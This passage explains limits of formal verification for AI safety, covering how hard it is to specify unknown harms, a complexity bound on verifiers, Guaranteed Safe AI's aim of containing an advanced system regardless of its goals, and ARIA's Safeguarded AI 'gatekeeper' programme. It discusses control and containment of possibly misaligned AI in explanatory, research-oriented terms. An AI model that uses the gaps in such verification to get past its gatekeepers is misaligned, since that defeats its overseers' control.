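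Specifications are also hard to write for harms that nobody can list. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify arbitrary ones. Another commenter accepted this for a program's own behaviour, but asked how anyone could specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in another computer on the internet through a series of ordinary requests. The specification would have to describe every system that the program might affect. A goal region is simpler because it refers only to the agent, but for the same reason it gives little information about harm elsewhere.

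*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a limit on verification that holds even with a perfect specification. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any fixed verifier that never approves a violation is unable to certify compliant cases above some level of complexity. As with Rice's theorem, this does not make the certificates it does issue any less valid.

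*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers the approach unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. For a highly advanced system, it states that the aim is to contain the system, whatever its goals, and release only results that pass the check, rather than to guide or alter those goals. A certificate for goals is thus a more ambitious use of proofs than the one the paper defends.

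Their largest practical effort has since moved further towards ordinary engineering. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that AI had advanced faster than he expected. He cancelled a plan to fund a specialist team to train AI systems to use the programme's tools, because ordinary models would probably learn to use them anyway. The programme would now prioritise the tools themselves, and his leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

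By May 2026, Ammann had taken over as director and judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Her plan lists barrier functions among the certificates the tools should support. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the system to verify is software that people can read.
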